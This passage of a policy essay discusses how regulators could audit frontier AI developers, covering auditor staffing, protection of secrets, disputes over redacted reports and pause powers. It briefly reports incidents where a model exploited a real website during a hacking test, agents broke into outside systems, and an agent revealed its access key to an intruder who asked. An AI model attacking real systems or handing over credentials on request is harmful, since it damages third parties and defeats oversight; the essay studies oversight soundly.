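CAISI could not spend its whole budget this way, because it also tests models, writes standards and studies Chinese AI. METR's figure is high for a government team, since a nonprofit that hires from AI developers probably pays more than the government does. Even so, five teams would cost $34 million to $45 million a year, about a third to a half of the amount in the June draft.

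Five teams might not be enough. Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditors for advanced AI. They scaled up the staffing of other regulators according to the industry's revenue, a method they call a rough first attempt. It would give absurdly high numbers if revenue kept growing while the number of developers stayed at five. Their more useful estimate is that testing a model for a single serious threat could take up to a dozen people. If each of the five largest developers needed separate teams for biology, hacking, sabotage and automated research, the state would need up to 240 testers, on top of the 75 to 100 people reading records and interviewing staff. Testers can move between companies, so the real number should be lower, but a total in the hundreds is plausible if the state does the testing itself.

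If private evaluators do the testing under government direction, the government needs fewer people but has to be good at choosing and checking them. The cost is small either way. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so a 0.3% levy would raise at least $10 million a year from each one, enough for a team the size of those that inspect banks. The levy alone would not solve the hiring problem, because IFP expects senior researchers to want more than the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. Congress would have to let the inspectorate pay more, and the inspectorate would have to use that authority, whereas the NRC has mostly failed to use its own.

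## Protecting secrets, publishing findings and ordering changes

Suppose an auditor discovers that a machine a developer uses for hacking tests is connected to the internet, though staff believed it was not. The evidence is a set of transcripts in which an unreleased model breaks into other people's computers. The company needs to know within the hour and the public should know eventually, but criminals would pay well for the transcripts. The outcome depends partly on what the auditor may take away and publish. In 2026 the American developers and their evaluators mostly negotiated these terms in private. It also depends on whether anyone can order the company to stop the tests, and hardly anyone had that power.

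### What an auditor could leak

Model weights are probably the easiest secret to protect from an auditor, though developers worry a great deal about them because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. The weights can stay on guarded servers while the auditor sends tests to the model, and few audit questions require a copy.

Training methods are harder to contain because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and someone can pass one on in conversation or read it off a screen. An auditor who wants to know what a training run rewarded will almost inevitably learn some of these methods.

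The simplest way to protect customer data is to withhold it. According to NDTV, even the METR staff embedded at Anthropic have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network). Dangerous test results are harder to withhold, because they are often what the auditor is there to read. For example, the transcript of a biology test that the model passed may contain the instructions that the company's filters are meant to block.

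Auditors may also be easier to steal from than developers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that it had suffered two security incidents that spring. In March, one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud machine through an AI-written web app. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login check. An intruder found the site and got one of the agents to reveal its access key by asking for it. Over the next three weeks, the intruder used the key to send about $600,000 worth of queries to a developer's public models. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations routinely use huge volumes of queries and partly because the developer had given it free credits, so there was no spending limit.

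The second incident came closer to exposing real secrets. In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished data accessible, including some confidential model outputs that should never have been in the database. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes nobody took sensitive data in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses and has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

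A researcher put a METR key on a private machine despite METR's precautions. In February, METR (2026) had described rules that let only the people evaluating an unreleased model query it or read its answers, and everyone referred to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff log in from approved devices, software monitors the logs for unusual behaviour, and new employees go through background checks and practise answering awkward questions. METR also warns them against saying that they *don't* have access to a model, since a listener can then work out by elimination which models they do have access to.

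Protecting secrets is one reason to place auditors inside the developer. Remote testing sends confidential outputs to the evaluator's systems, whereas an embedded evaluator can leave nearly everything on the developer's. Anthropic gave METR's six employees company hardware, which helps with access and spares METR from storing much of what they read.

### One auditor and seven risks

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) offer a way to sort these dangers in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts, some of whom work for frontier developers. Their Access–Risk Matrix gives a rough severity rating to each pairing of six types of access with seven security risks. The types of access range from sending queries to seeing a model's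 internals, training data, evaluation data and computing infrastructure. For each risk, they propose safeguards and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible.

The auditor with the hacking transcripts has access to evaluation data. The table shows how each of the seven risks applies to that type of access and lists safeguards that would suit it.

| Risk | What could go wrong with the transcripts | Safeguard |
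|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Very little, since transcripts contain no weights | Keep the weights on a separate system |
| Capability reconstruction | A rival trains its own model on the raw reasoning | Let the auditor read on screen, with no bulk downloads |
| Model manipulation | Nothing, if the auditor can only read | Read-only login |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone learns which prompts got round the safeguards | Small audit team; no working prompts in notes |
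| Accidental exposure | Extracts end up in the wrong place, as at METR in May | Company laptop; a check on whatever leaves the building |
| Credential compromise | A thief uses the auditor's login to read everything the auditor can | Physical security key; alerts for unusual reading |
| Access persistence | The login still works after the audit ends | Expiry date on every login |

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation as a possible result of these seven risks rather than a separate risk. Weaponisation is the main worry here because the transcripts may describe working attacks. Most of the danger comes from copying, so a terminal that lets the auditor read and search but not download would remove much of it. The auditor could still remember some of the material, but not a few hundred pages of exploit code.

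The answers change if the auditor wants to rerun the test. That requires a live model with its refusals turned down, so read-only access no longer works, and the test itself may hurt someone. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test run by Irregular, the outside firm whose environment was online in Anthropic's cases. Irregular gave the model an invented target to attack, but the target's name matched a real web domain. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the model exploited the real website.

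Hurel and colleagues do not cover government regulators. A government inspector would need the same safeguards as a private evaluator, plus protection for any information that reaches the government's own computers.

### Safeguards that can spoil an audit

In October, Reuters reported on talks between evaluators and the two leading American developers about how to prevent leaks. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carried the story, one idea was to have company employees observe embedded teams at work. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

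Having a company observer accompany auditors would make the visits much less useful. An engineer will not mention a skipped safety check in front of the observer, even if it is an open secret. The observer would also tell the company which line of inquiry the auditor was following, whereas nuclear plants are not even allowed to tell their staff that an inspector has arrived. Interviews should therefore have no observer. Logging the auditor's searches has a milder version of the same problem, because anyone who reads the log can see what the auditor is investigating. The company could keep the log but let only a few security staff open it, and only when an alert suggests that the auditor is copying files.

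A ban on working at two developers has better reasons behind it, because someone who works at both Anthropic and OpenAI could let something slip by accident. But so few organisations can do this work that applying the ban to whole organisations would leave most developers without a good evaluator. METR has run pilot assessments with five developers. A ban on individuals would be enough if the organisation also kept its teams apart, as METR already does for unreleased models. The drawback is that nobody would see two companies' monitoring systems and so be able to tell when one is unusually weak. Someone in the organisation therefore needs to be able to compare the teams' conclusions, without the technical details.

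### Who has the last word on a report

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October.

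Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Developers already use contracts with some evaluators that can bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and Reuters had seen one such contract.

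In practice, redacting a report can come close to approving it. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of METR's report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public information while the report was being prepared, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. The researchers, who would have had reason to object otherwise, said that their main conclusions stayed the same. But protecting trade secrets does not require changing a report's tone, so a contract that allows redaction should let the company remove specified facts but not rewrite the rest.

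METR proposed its own conditions on 14 October: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits of access. The next day Anthropic announced three tiers of access.

Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still make redactions, but they may challenge these publicly. The third tier, whose only member so far is METR, adds employee-like access and has similar publication rights. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, and that it can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly criticise a redaction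 as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

These are good terms for METR. The first tier is harder to defend, though a company can reasonably be careful with a firm it barely knows, and SecureBio has already published a pilot review of an earlier report. Anthropic decides when an evaluator moves up, which gives evaluators hoping to move up a reason to be agreeable. If Anthropic refused to approve a review, the public might also never learn that the review had taken place. Anthropic could easily fix this by announcing each review when it begins and publishing a reason if no report follows.

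### What Anthropic blacked out

METR's November report, which put the speed of Anthropic's research at about twice the earlier pace, came out under older and much looser terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the report's findings depended on the missing material. According to a METR statement quoted by thezvi, METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

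Some information never reached METR. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff, on a range of subjects agreed beforehand that excluded particularly sensitive ones. It received most of what it requested, but in a few cases Anthropic judged the data too sensitive to share.

Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained further in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that a public account of what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He said this would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, and said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

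METR complained that the redactions kept readers from weighing the evidence themselves or comparing it with evidence from elsewhere. Much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it, according to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints the report in German. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal on a question this important.

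McCandlish makes a serious argument that if AI is speeding up research in a dangerous way, a safety report shouldn't add to the danger by publishing the methods. But the argument also suits Anthropic commercially, and nobody outside the company can check how far it applies. It clearly covers a training technique. It applies less well to a staff count or a growth rate, from which a rival could learn that Anthropic is doing well but not how. METR's point also carries more weight because the experts disagreed about what the evidence meant. One trusted person can read a clear measurement on everyone's behalf, but ambiguous evidence needs several independent readers.

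thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as the price of getting the report at all. thezvi also backed a suggestion by Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. A subpoena might well work. It would be simpler if a public body had received the report to begin with.

### A full report, a public report and a note between them

METR already writes separate private and public reports. For its *Frontier Risk Report* in the spring, it wrote a private report for each of the four companies, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and it then wrote a public report. But no one with authority over the companies sees everything. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers' assessors would send their findings to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, and officials could ask for the unredacted report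 and the material behind it.

In the case of the hacking transcripts, the full report to the regulator would name the model, the flaw that let it out, the systems it entered and the employees who knew. The public report might say that a test machine was online for 11 days, that a model entered three outside systems, and that the company has told the owners. A note would list what is missing and whether it affects the conclusions. For example, the auditor might have withheld the technical flaw until the company repairs it, which does not affect the conclusions. The company might also have removed the number of earlier alerts, which the auditor's criticism of its staff depends on. The note would help readers see which redaction to dispute.

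METR has shown that such notes are workable. A table in its November report lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, and METR says that the table or the text covers every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 had only five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. Four footnotes cited intellectual property, but METR (2026) said in its March review that one of those passages contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. The fifth cited public safety, and METR thought it should also have cited "operational security". METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without much improving public understanding.

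Unlike those five redactions, the November ones were not easy to settle. The regulator could decide disputes like the one in November, since it would hold both versions. The company would have to justify each redaction within a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, or the passage would go into the public report. Redactions could also expire, because a training technique that gives Anthropic a large advantage in November 2026 may be common knowledge by the end of 2027. Biological instructions would need a permanent exception.

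The auditor should not need the regulator's permission to publish the note. Officials may have reasons to keep a finding quiet, for example if they approved the model. Keeping it quiet is harder if the auditor can say publicly that the most important evidence is missing.

### When the government leaks

Secrets shared with a government can also be stolen. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told Congress that intruders had broken into its email and accessed highly sensitive information about the condition of the banks it examines. Some large banks then sent it less information electronically. An AI inspectorate would be a more attractive target, because one break-in could expose the plans of five competing companies.

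The law provides for punishment and compensation after a secret is disclosed. Under the Trade Secrets Act, federal employees who disclose confidential business information without legal authority commit a crime and face up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. An exemption in the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets. A developer might also win compensation for a disclosure that broke a legal promise of confidentiality. These protections do little against theft by a foreign intelligence service, and compensation cannot restore secrecy.

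A better way to protect secrets is for the government to hold fewer of them. The regulator's copy of the report could describe the evidence without reproducing it, while the transcripts stay on the developer's premises, where officials could read them. The regulator would keep a hash of each file so that it could later tell if the company had altered one. This would be slower for officials than having everything on their own computers, but nuclear inspectors are able to work on site at plants.

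Deliberate misuse is harder to guard against. An official could pass one company's methods to a favoured rival or leak an embarrassing finding before an election. The government might also want to use inspection findings for its own purposes. If an inspector read transcripts in which a model discovered an unknown flaw in common software, an intelligence agency would be interested in exploiting it, while the software's owner would want to fix it. A law could forbid using inspection material for anything except safety and its enforcement, require a log of every official who reads it, and let an inspector general investigate complaints. These measures would help against a dishonest official, but less against a president who wanted the rule broken. In that case, a company would have to rely on the courts, Congress and the press.

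That remaining risk is a reason to limit what inspectors collect, but a weak reason to have no inspectors. The companies' secrets are already exposed to staff, contractors and invited evaluators, and everyone outside the companies bears the risk of a model that no outsider has checked.

### Four kinds of order

A regulator that receives the report on the hacking transcripts has to be able to do something about it. The table compares four powers.

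| Power | Where it exists or who proposes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a repair | Bank examiners' "matters requiring attention" | Companies can let findings pile up |
| Fine | California, New York, the EU's AI Act | Comes late, and may cost less than obeying |
| Blocked release | Hawley–Blumenthal bill; Article 93 of the EU's AI Act | Does little about models used only inside the company |
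| Emergency stop | FRONTIER Act; American mine inspections | A mistaken stop can be expensive |

A deadline suits most findings. The regulator could, for example, give the company ten days to isolate its test machines and show an inspector that it has done so. Missed deadlines need consequences, as Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings show. Whether an appeal suspends the order also matters. An American employer who contests a workplace safety citation in good faith usually doesn't have to fix the hazard until the case ends, whereas a mine operator generally has to fix it in the meantime. The mining rule is the sensible one for AI, because models change so quickly that by the end of an ordinary appeal the company would have replaced the model and probably the test machines.

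Fines back up the deadlines, and their size decides whether they work. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation, and New York's RAISE Act up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a new model would raise revenue by 10% at a developer earning $5 billion a year, the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, each day of delay would cost the developer about $1.4 million. Paying California's maximum fine for one violation would cost it less than waiting a day. The EU's maximum fine would be $150 million, equal to the cost of about 110 days of delay.

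The EU's AI Act gives regulators the most power over releases. Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the sale of a model, or withdraw or recall it. Developers that don't comply risk a fine. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make government testing a condition of sale. But power over releases would not have helped with OpenAI's internal prototype, which the company never meant to sell, and the useful order in June 2026 would have been to stop one test.

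No American proposal clearly provides for that order. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk and only if the secretary could defend the suspension at a hearing. The alert of 27 June did not indicate such a risk. Both limits are reasonable for a power that could shut down a product with millions of users, but they leave a large gap between a deadline of some weeks and a full suspension.

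Mine safety law fills the same gap with a narrower power. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order people out of the affected part of the mine, and the operator can challenge the order afterwards. An AI inspector could similarly be allowed to pause one test or disconnect one group of agents for 72 hours, after which the order would lapse unless a senior official confirmed it. If an inspector had paused OpenAI's evaluation on 27 June, staff would have had three days to look again at what the agents were doing, about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A mistaken pause would have delayed one experiment by three days.

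One objection is that a nervous inspector could constantly pause tests, which are themselves a safety measure. Inspectors would also need to understand what they are looking at, and even OpenAI's own staff saw the same alert and carried on. Counting each inspector's pauses, and how many turned out to be justified, would at least show which inspectors pause too often.

### The cost of waiting, and of not having the staff

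Delay also harms the public, because a model held back for a month isn't finding software flaws for the people who repair them. A rule that applied in only one country would also help developers elsewhere. In the example above, a four-week hold would cost the developer roughly $38 million, which is substantial but small next to the $10 billion that a company in the top tier has spent on AI over three years. Developers can avoid much of that cost by letting the auditor start during training, which embedded evaluators can do and remote testers usually can't. Holding every developer to the same review would also cost each of them less, because its domestic rivals would be waiting too.

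A more damaging criticism is that a review with a deadline and no veto constrains a company only as much as the reviewers' capacity allows. The voluntary reviews under the June executive order last 30 days, after which the developer may release the model regardless of what the reviewers found or missed. If the reviewers have enough people to examine hacking but not biology, the developer can release the model with biology unexamined. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who has seen the same problem in security audits, told Global Security Mag that two auditors make real findings in the areas they have time to examine, and that the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

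An agency that could veto any release but had only a handful of testers would either delay the whole industry or start approving models it had barely examined. Which of these happens depends partly on whether the law treats the agency's silence as approval. American drug regulation does so for early trials. A company may usually begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plans, unless the Food and Drug Administration puts the trial on hold. To sell the drug, the company has to wait for explicit approval.

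AI law could draw a similar line. For a minor update, the company could release the model when the review period ended unless the regulator objected. For a model with much greater dangerous abilities, the company would have to wait for a decision, and the regulator would have to publish its reasons if it needed more than one extension. In both cases the reviewer should list the areas it did not have time to examine, so that nobody mistakes an unfinished review for one that found no problems.
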